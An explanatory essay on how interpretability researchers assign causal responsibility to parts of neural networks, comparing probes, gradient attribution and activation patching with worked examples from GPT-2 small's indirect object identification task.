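# Causal responsibility of neurons, components and parameters in neural networks: what evidence it takes

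## How a network computes, and three ways to credit its parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and training sets the numbers those steps use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computation inside it. They often say that one part of a network causes something the network does, for instance that a certain neuron causes a language model to choose a plural verb. Such claims can matter in practice. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) consider a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on a concept of toxicity inside the model, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. A refusal of the first kind is much more likely to carry over safely to new requests. Telling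 which kind it is requires knowing which internal parts produced the refusal, and researchers disagree about what evidence settles that.

Given the words "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. The model contains 144 attention heads, units that carry information from one word of a text to another. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked all the heads by their effect on such answers, using two methods on the same 50 prompts. Activation patching replaces a head's value with its value from a run on another sentence, then runs the rest of the model. It gave head 4.11 a score of 0.765 and ranked it seventh. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of that replacement without carrying it out. It gave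 the same head a score of 0.174 and ranked it 27th.

Someone who keeps the top 20 heads as the explanation of the answer would therefore include head 4.11 under one method and leave it out under the other. The two lists share the other 19 heads, so they differ only at the margin. Zhang and Wang treat activation patching as the "gold-standard" and the difference as an error in the gradient method, which not everyone would accept without argument.

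### What happens in a forward pass

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small). One run from input to output is called a forward pass. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which then stay the same for every input. During a forward pass, the model uses these weights to compute activations, the values that depend on the input.

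A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, typically one that flattens negative values towards zero. The result is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP works on each token's vector separately, so information can pass between tokens only through the attention heads. Some of a head's weights determine how much it draws on each earlier position in the text, and others determine what it copies from there. A head's label gives its layer and its place within that layer, both counted from zero, so 4.11 is the last head of the fifth layer.

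Heads and MLPs do not hand their results to one another directly. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, from which all later parts read. If x is the residual stream as it enters a layer, h₀ to h₁₁ are the layer's heads and m is its MLP, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer norm, the layer computes

r = x + h₀(x) + … + h₁₁(x)

new x = r + m(r)

So an early head can influence the output through its own term in the sum and through what later components compute from the sum. After the last layer, another weight matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The probability of a token is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

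The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output would change if that activation changed by a tiny amount and everything after it responded. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every activation. Training uses the corresponding gradients for the weights to adjust them, and interpretability researchers use the same method to study activations.

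### A causal graph with nothing hidden

A network's computation can be represented as a causal graph. Each activation is a node, with an arrow to it from every value in its formula. Mueller and colleagues propose treating a network's computation graph as the full causal graph that explains how inputs become outputs, with every component in between as a mediator, a node that passes on an influence. A component here is any part singled out for study, such as a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons).

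In a neural network, the code determines which values feed into which others, and the weights determine by how much. Anyone with a copy can set a node to any value and compute what follows, whereas an epidemiologist has to infer the arrows of a causal graph from incomplete data. Even with this access, people still disagree about how to assign causal responsibility to a network's parts.

The complete graph is far too large to serve as an explanation. Researchers want a much smaller one that contains only the parts that mattered, in terms a person can follow. To build it, they must decide what counts as a part. A vector of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, a number with 232 digits when n = 768, and unlimited possible directions. Researchers must also decide what it means for a part to have mattered on a given input, and knowing every arrow in the complete graph is not enough to settle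 this.

### The task and its measure

The sentence about John and Mary comes from a test called indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced. Each sentence names two people, then repeats one name as the subject of a second clause. The correct continuation is the other name, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, using names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a short list of common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so sentences from the same template line up position by position.

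The task can be solved by finding all the names so far, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, and they assign steps to particular heads. Three "name mover" heads, including 9.9, copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. Wang and colleagues describe head 4.11 as a previous-token head, which copies information about a word to the position just after it. In the example, it marks "and" as coming after "John", and later heads use that mark when the second "John" appears. (Zhang and Wang call 4.11 a duplicate-token head, which does not fit Wang and colleagues' findings about where it attends.) Head 4.11 therefore acts several steps before the answer, with much nonlinear computation in between.

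The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities. Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

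Its mean probability, however, was 49%, because other words took much of the rest. The logit difference ignores those words. A component that raises both names equally scores zero on this measure, even if the model would not have produced a name without it, so the choice of measure partly determines how much credit a component gets. Zhang and Wang scored heads by the log-probability of the right token instead, so their 0.765 is not on the same scale as the 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on IOI, probably because it uses a stricter rule for counting an answer as right.

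GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and findings about it may not hold in larger models. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found heads that affect the answer without attending to the two names. Researchers were still trying out new methods on the task in 2026 because they know unusually well how GPT-2 small performs it and can score a one-token answer without judgment calls.

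### Three kinds of evidence, and a network of three neurons

Researchers use three kinds of evidence to credit components. Observed activations show how a component's value varies with the input or the output while the network runs undisturbed. Gradients measure how fast the output would change if the component's value changed very slightly. Interventions measure how much the output changes when researchers set the component to a value it would not otherwise have taken and run the rest of the network.

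The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) ranks methods for finding responsible components roughly by the strength of their causal evidence. It treats activation size as mainly correlational, since a highly active component may not be necessary for anything. It places gradients in the middle and interventions highest, though it warns that patching can introduce artifacts. This ranking is a reasonable summary of common practice, but a network small enough to check by hand gives reason to doubt that the three kinds of evidence measure the same quantity with different accuracy.

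Let the input x be 0 or 1. Three neurons, a, b and c, each copy x, but c has no outgoing connections. The output is y = min(1, a + b), which a fourth neuron could compute as 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

| x | a | b | c | a + b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the input is 1, the output is 1, and commonly used methods score neuron a's contribution to that output as 0, 0.5 or 1. The scores differ because the methods define "contribution" differently. All three are calculated correctly from the full network, which fits on one line.

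In the network, a, b and y form an OR gate, in which either input is enough to produce the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that such structures can appear in real transformers, for example as redundant backup heads.

### What divides researchers

One dispute is whether a causal claim needs an intervention. It does not seem to in the three-neuron network, where anyone who reads the formula can see that c has no effect on y. Early work on neural networks proceeded in much the same way. Mueller and colleagues recount that in 1986 Rumelhart and his co-authors, in their paper on backpropagation, inspected each weight and activation and worked out by eye what rule the network had learned. Nobody can do that for a model with billions of weights, and studies of large models usually offer weaker evidence, such as showing that some property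 can be decoded from a layer's activations. Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, complain that researchers often describe such associations in the language of interventions. On their view, showing that refusal can be decoded from a layer does not justify any claim about what the layer does. It is harder to say whether weights and activations together could ever support a causal claim in a network too large to read through.

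Even those who want interventions disagree about whether gradients are an acceptable substitute. The case for gradients is mostly that they take less computation, since activation patching needs a separate run for each component, while a single backward pass covers them all. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons by attribution patching, which combines how much a neuron's activation differs between two inputs with how sensitive the output is to that neuron. It calls the neurons that score high on both "causally important for the task". Head 4.11 is a reason to hesitate, and there are much worse cases. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts, and the two sets of scores for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of only 0.006. Zhang and Wang,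 however, found a median error of only about 5% for attention heads in GPT-2 small. Whether gradients are an acceptable substitute seems to depend a great deal on which components are being scored, and in which model.

Interventions can also mislead. The comparisons just described treat activation patching as the truth, but its results depend on how it is done. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI sentences and counted a head as found if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean. When they made the contrasting input by replacing tokens, they found head 9.9, an important head because it is one of the three name movers, with each of three output measures. When they added random noise instead, they found it only with the logit difference.

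In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more general problem, which they call context distortion. To test a set of components in isolation, researchers replace the signals from everything outside the set, so the components no longer operate under the conditions of the intact network. Good performance may show only that the set works under the altered conditions, leaving open whether it produced the original behaviour.

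Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to single out one mechanism. For the small network's output of 1, the evidence equally supports "a produced it", "b produced it" and "a and b produced it together". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that transformers can also hold the same information in many components at once, and concludes that finding a location is a starting point for an explanation but is not an explanation by itself. Joshi and colleagues add that classifying evidence as associational, interventional or counterfactual shows which questions it can address but does not guarantee a single answer. One response is to keep running experiments until only one account survives. Another is to accept a class of equivalent accounts as the result, because if no intervention could tell two of them apart, there may be no fact about the network on which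 they differ.

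## Whether observed activations can support a causal claim

The argument against inferring causes from activations is that a component can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. Recording activations shows what information a component carries, but not whether anything later in the network depends on it. Finding a property in a component's activations therefore gives no grounds for saying that the component causes the behaviour.

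In the three-neuron network, neuron c predicts the output y perfectly but has no effect on it. Neurons a and b take the same values as c on both inputs, so any score computed only from recorded activations must give c the same credit as a, which does feed the output.

### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi and colleagues use his scheme to compare what interpretability papers claim with what their methods can establish. An associational question asks whether a component's value h helps to predict the output y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). An interventional question asks what happens to y, over a range of inputs, when someone sets h to a chosen value h′. Pearl writes the answer as p(y | do(h := h′)). A counterfactual question asks whether the answer the network gave to a particular prompt would have been different if h had been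 h′. Neuron c's value helps to predict the output, but setting it to another value doesn't change the output over a range of inputs and wouldn't have changed the answer to the particular prompt. Evidence from one level does not in general settle a question at a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching normally reaches only the second level, because a counterfactual also requires a model of the hidden factors that stay fixed while h changes. This seems too strict for claims about activations. Fixing the prompt and the weights leaves no hidden factors to infer, so running the same prompt with h set to h′ gives the output that would have resulted. Their caution makes more sense for claims about concepts, such as "the model refused because it took the request to be toxic", because nobody knows the formula that connects toxicity to the activations.

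Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026 to see how often claims go beyond their evidence. They assigned one level to each claim's method and another to its wording. Training a classifier on activations counted as a first-level (associational) method, and patching and ablation as second-level (interventional) methods. "Correlates with" was first-level wording, "mediates" second-level, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" third-level. The wording ranked above the method in 99 of the 185 claims that could be scored (53.5%). In 76 of these the difference was one level, typically because a paper described a patching result as "the circuit". The other 23 used third-level wording for results from first-level methods, a large share of the 36 claims based on such methods. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how readers could interpret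 a sentence, and that a mismatch does not make the finding wrong.

The estimate that about half of the claims are overstated is uncertain. According to the appendix, a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations under human oversight, and a fact-check covered 43 of the claims. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then repeated the classification. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. The second score was below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34% of the claims. The share of claims classified as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model, and was 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with a fixed prompt.

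The annotators' instructions class "encodes" as a third-level claim, but a checklist at the end of the same appendix lists "X encodes Y" as an associational claim. If authors use "encodes" to mean only that a classifier can recover the property, many of the largest mismatches disappear.

### Probes and what they recover

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe may score highly because the activations encode the property in an accessible form, or because the probe learned to do the task on its own. Whether the model uses the property is a separate question.

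Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test to separate what a representation encodes from what the probe learns by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for the part of speech of each word, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word goes with which tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags was little evidence about ELMo. A linear probe scored almost as high on the real tags (97.2%) but much lower on the random ones (71.2%).

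Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one seems to represent parts of speech better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

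*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language and rewards pure memorisation, because it gives a word like "love" only one tag, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested that this probe learned little by itself. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations already carry, so a high score on the control task may reflect information in the activations rather than what the probe learned.

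A control is more useful when researchers design it to rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. To account for this, the control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control.

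No control of this kind addresses the second premise of the argument, that finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a property, such as the tense of a verb or the number of its subject, with models trained on tasks that did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. Networks evidently encode information that their task does not require.

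### Removing what a probe finds

The next step is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe used from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT's last layer still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

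Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly because they were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
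| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Grammatical relations were the hardest property to decode, and removing them did the most damage. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties, but with only six data points they were unlikely to detect one unless it was very strong.

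The drops in accuracy are hard to interpret, because the method deleted 738 directions for grammatical relations and only 22 for the ends of phrases. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 left little of them, and deleting random directions did nearly as much harm. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they used the original method, random deletion did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the properties, so the method gave no evidence that BERT used either. They then tried a method that deletes only one direction per label, at most 45 in all. Removing grammatical relations this way left accuracy at 79.5%, and removing fine parts of speech left it at 65.4%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it near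 94%. These results suggest that BERT uses both, but removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by only 15 points, compared with 87 with the original method.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to retest phrase boundaries, which are the clearest example of information that is present and unused. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and that the information simply remains at the end. When they hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered the score by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. So "unused" here means unused by the last step of the network when the word is already visible. This is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use information that can be decoded from its activations, but it does not show that BERT ignores phrase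 boundaries altogether.

### Selective neurons

Probes usually look at a whole layer. Researchers also credit single neurons on the strength of what activates them, and a neuron that responds only to dogs is an appealing candidate for the cause of the answer "dog". Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this idea in image classifiers. They scored each unit by

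selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest its mean on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a larger one trained on photographs of ten kinds of object it was −0.428, so the selective units there tended to matter less than the others.

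The result depends on removing one unit at a time, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that this can mislead when several units do the same job. In the three-neuron network, setting a to zero leaves y at 1 because b is enough, so a would seem to do nothing, just like c. A later study confirmed the result for single units and also tested removing many units together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) interprets the group-removal experiment as a sign that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

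In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Morcos and Matthew Leavitt penalised selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* reports that networks trained this way did not need selective units and sometimes did better without them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity does matter in the first passes through the training data. These findings concern what networks need in order to learn, and a trained network may still rely on selective units even if it could have learned without them. There is still fairly good evidence that a unit's selectivity does not show how much the trained network depends on it.

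Advocates of feature visualisation say that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, but this is also open to doubt. The method adjusts a synthetic image step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who understood the cause should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. There were five conditions with fifty participants each, and the reference images differed between conditions.

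Participants were right 67% of the time with feature visualisations, the same as with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, and 60% of the time with no reference images. Guessing gives 50%, and a simple rule of choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered achieved 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants. The experiment concerns only what activates a unit. Someone could predict a unit's activation perfectly without knowing what it does to the network's output, as in the case of neuron c.

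### Working out effects from the weights

The best reply to all this is that anyone studying a network can also examine its weights, which fully specify the mechanism. Reading the formula for y was enough to rule out neuron c. The argument at the start of this section is sound if activations are the only evidence, but it fails once the weights are also used.

Attention weights provide partial evidence for a causal claim. For each position in a text, an attention head assigns every earlier token a weight αⱼ, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the sum of αⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from token j. The weights depend on the input, so they are activations, not parameters. They are used to compute the output, whereas finding a property with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. But a token's contribution also depends on its vector. Suppose a head gives "John" a weight of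 0.9 and "Mary" a weight of 0.1, and that at full weight John's vector would add 1 unit to some score and Mary's would add 20. John then contributes 0.9 units and Mary contributes 2, even though Mary receives less attention. If the two vectors were identical, the head could divide its attention between them in any way without changing its output.

The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output is largely about what attention weights leave out, the vector each weight multiplies. Joshi and colleagues class pictures of attention as first-level evidence, and list "this head performs X", inferred from such pictures, among the common overstatements. That is fair when the pictures are the only evidence. Multiplying each weight by its vector gives the token's actual share of the head's output, but doesn't show what later components do with it.

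Direct logit attribution applies the same idea to the whole model. A logit is the dot product of the last residual-stream vector with a fixed vector for the token in question. Since the residual stream is a sum, the logit splits into one term per component. For the sentence about John and Mary, the method has four steps:

1. Run the model and record what each component adds at the last position.
2. Subtract John's output vector from Mary's to get a direction d.
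3. Take the dot product of d with each component's addition.
4. Check that the results sum to the logit difference.

The final layer norm rescales the whole vector, so researchers hold its scale at the value it took in that run.

In a two-dimensional example, let Mary's output vector be (1, 0) and John's (0, 1), so that d = (1, −1). Head A adds (3, 1), head B adds (1, 1), and a later MLP adds (0.5, −1). Their scores are 2, 0 and 1.5. The final vector is (4.5, 1), so the logit difference is 3.5, the sum of the scores. Each score can be calculated without an experiment, but it is still a causal quantity, because it is the amount by which the logit difference would fall if someone deleted that term from the sum and left the others unchanged.

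The last condition also limits the method. Suppose the MLP responds only to what head B writes and would add nothing without it. Removing B then leaves (3, 1), a difference of 2, so B was responsible for 1.5 of the original 3.5 even though it scored 0. Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the output, while the total effect also includes what it does through later components. The method can therefore miss the importance of a component like head 4.11 in GPT-2 small, which marks positions for later heads to use.

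### Late layers or early ones

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two kinds of effect in reward models, networks that score a chatbot's responses to guide its training. A reward model outputs a single number, r = w·h + b, where h is the final vector and w is a fixed weight vector, so the output splits into a sum over components exactly as a logit does. Nadaf studied two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs.

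The last layers rank highest by attribution. In both models, Skywork and ArmoRM, the final MLP was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs of responses on each of the three qualities for which Nadaf lists counts (helpfulness, safety and correctness). Nadaf measured total effects by patching each of the 64 components with its activations from the worse response of a pair. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the first MLP had the largest effect (30.3), followed by the second MLP (11.5) and the first attention layer (6.1), while the late MLPs had almost none. The rank correlation between attribution and patching averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

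The comparison used patching on only one pair of responses for each quality, which gave six results in all, probably because patching all the components for a single pair took about half an hour. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to +0.125, and only three differed clearly from zero. On Skywork's correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the network had the largest effects, so the largest effects were not always in early layers either.

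Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy, saying that parallel paths make up for the loss of a late MLP. This cannot be right for the final MLP, because only a rescaling and the output come after it. If its term in the sum changes, the score should change by about as much. More likely, the two methods made different comparisons. A component that adds 5.6 to the scores of both responses has a large attribution, but swapping its value on one response for its value on the other changes nothing. The 30.3 is also odd, because the scores of the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by only 6.4 on average. Patching one early layer may have produced a run unlike either of the originals. The comparison therefore shows that the two rankings can differ, but it gives little reason to treat the patching scores as the correct ones.

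Total effects have no equally simple formula. In the two-dimensional example, finding head B's total effect meant working out what the MLP would have added without it. In a real model, this has to be worked out for every later head and MLP, each of which is nonlinear and depends on those before it. The weights determine the answer, so the reply to the original argument holds in principle. In practice, the general way to get an exact answer is to change B's value and recompute everything after it, which is itself an intervention.

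## What an intervention on a component establishes

On the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward and Judea Pearl helped develop, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must set X from outside, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes, and it can affect Y only through X. Moving a barometer's needle by hand doesn't bring rain, so the needle doesn't cause rain, however well it predicts rain. Likewise, neuron c in the three-neuron network predicts the output without affecting it.

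Clean interventions are rare outside computing. A drug meant to lower blood pressure may also act directly on the heart, and then a trial cannot separate the two effects. In a network, overwriting one number leaves everything computed before it unchanged, so the change can reach the output only through that number. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) points out that many rival theories of causation are appealing because such evidence is hard to get in settings like clinical trials, which is not a problem in networks. One rival theory treats causation as the transfer of a conserved quantity, and Mueller finds it unclear what a transformer would conserve.

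The account leaves open which new value to write in, what state the rest of the network should be in, and which output to measure. Researchers have to choose, and their choices matter a good deal.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x be a prompt that the model answers correctly and x′ a similar prompt with a different answer. Write Y(x) for the output measure on x, M(x) for a component's value on x, and Y(x, M(x′)) for the output when the model runs on x but the component takes its value from x′. Changing the whole prompt has a total effect, which divides into an indirect effect that passes through the component and a direct effect that bypasses it:

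total = Y(x) − Y(x′)

indirect = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

direct = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′)

These are effects of the prompt, and the names change confusingly when we describe the component's own effects. The prompt's indirect effect through M is M's total effect, which includes every path from M to the logits. M's direct effect is only the part that goes straight to the logits. For head B in the two-dimensional example, the direct effect was 0 out of a total of 1.5.

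Path patching isolates one route by passing a component's new value along a single connection, while everything else that reads from the component still receives the old value. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two possible circuits that give the same results when whole components are replaced. In the first, head A affects the output only through head B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and boosts or dampens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them by testing the direct path from A to the output, which exists only in the second circuit.

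### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

A convenient partner for the sentence about John and Mary is the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary": "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now John. Researchers call the original the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt. One common form of activation patching then has four steps:

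1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save each head's output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference, still taken as Mary minus John.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one and let everything after it respond.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2, then repeat step 3 for the next head.

Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change from patching by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. For example, if the clean run gives 3.5 and the corrupted run gives −3.5, a head that raises the patched run to −1.4 recovers 2.1 of the gap of 7 and scores 0.3. When Zhang and Nanda restored together the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, the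 score was 1.04, so these heads were enough to turn one answer into the other.

### Replacing a value and adding to it

Ablation replaces a component's value without requiring a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the value to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, and resampled ablation uses the value from some other prompt. Suppose a head adds 12 to a score on prompts about cats and 8 on prompts about dogs, and the two kinds are equally common. On a cat prompt, zero ablation lowers the score by 12 and mean ablation lowers it by 2. Resampled ablation lowers it by 4 if the new value comes from a dog prompt and leaves it unchanged if the value comes from another cat prompt.

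All four figures are correct. The zero-ablation figure includes the 8 that the head adds on every prompt, which later components may treat as a constant. Mean ablation excludes the head's average contribution, and resampling measures only the effect of what differs between two particular prompts. Mueller considers zero ablation unprincipled unless zero is the component's normal resting value. Mean ablation can also put components in a state that no input produces. For example, if two neurons' joint values always lie on a circle, their mean is the circle's centre.

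Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend patching in values from a chosen prompt, because the choice of prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" detects components that respond to which leader is named. It misses components that establish that the answer should be a country, since they behave the same way on both prompts. A head with no effect in this experiment may still be essential to the answer.

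An intervention can also add to a component's value instead of replacing it. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, call replacement a "structural" intervention and addition a "parametric" one. A replaced component no longer depends on its causes, whereas after an addition it still responds to the input. For one component on one prompt, the two are equivalent, because adding v − a to a value a gives v. Over several prompts, they can have different effects. In the three-neuron network, setting a to 0 leaves the output correct for both inputs. Subtracting 1 from a also leaves the output correct when the input is 1, but when the input is 0 it makes both a and y equal to −1, an output the network never gives without intervention.

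Ernst and colleagues made models perform tasks, such as translating English into French, without examples in the prompt. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, adding fitted amounts to between 1 and 64 of the neurons in the attention heads (fewer than 0.1%) was typically enough. These results show that adding to these neurons can produce the behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on the same neurons when it translates from examples, because the fitting procedure searched for whatever amounts worked.

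### Spoiling a working run and restoring a failing one

The four steps above put a clean value into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run. In the three-neuron network, let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. Noising neuron a sets it to 0 while b stays at 1, and the output remains 1. Denoising neuron a sets it to 1 while b stays at 0, and the output rises from 0 to 1. The measured effect of neuron a is therefore 0 under noising and 1 under denoising, although the computation is the same.

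If the output needed both neurons, as in an AND gate, the scores would swap:

| Output | Noising a | Denoising a | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: y = min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND: y = max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising tests whether a value is necessary, meaning that the output suffers without it in a run that otherwise works. Denoising tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the output in a run that otherwise fails. Both results depend on the rest of the run. In the OR gate, a is unnecessary only because b is 1. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a component's activity where it is present and injecting it where it is absent.

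Even so, "sufficient" is easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", but the saved value put back into the neuron was computed from the head's output. The experiment shows that this value is sufficient, which is a much weaker claim than that the neuron could do the task by itself.

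Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived a formula for the gap between the two scores. They call it the interaction:

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′)) + Y(x′)

The noising score equals the denoising score plus this interaction. In the OR gate, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the denoising score is 1, so the noising score is 0. The interaction depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is between those points. If the later computation is linear, apart from a constant, the interaction is zero and the two scores are equal.

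(The names in this literature are a trap. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising quantity, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and use the term for the noising one.)

To see how much the choice between noising and denoising matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each method and correlated the two rankings. The tasks included subject-verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a year so that it is later than one already given.

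| Task | Contrasting prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changed from singular to plural, or the reverse | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names exchanged | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | More substantial change | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
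| Greater-than | More substantial change | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The direction hardly matters when the prompts are nearly identical, but it matters a great deal when they differ more, and the lowest correlations are in models larger than GPT-2 small. This is a concern because many researchers treat the method as the standard for checking methods that need less compute.

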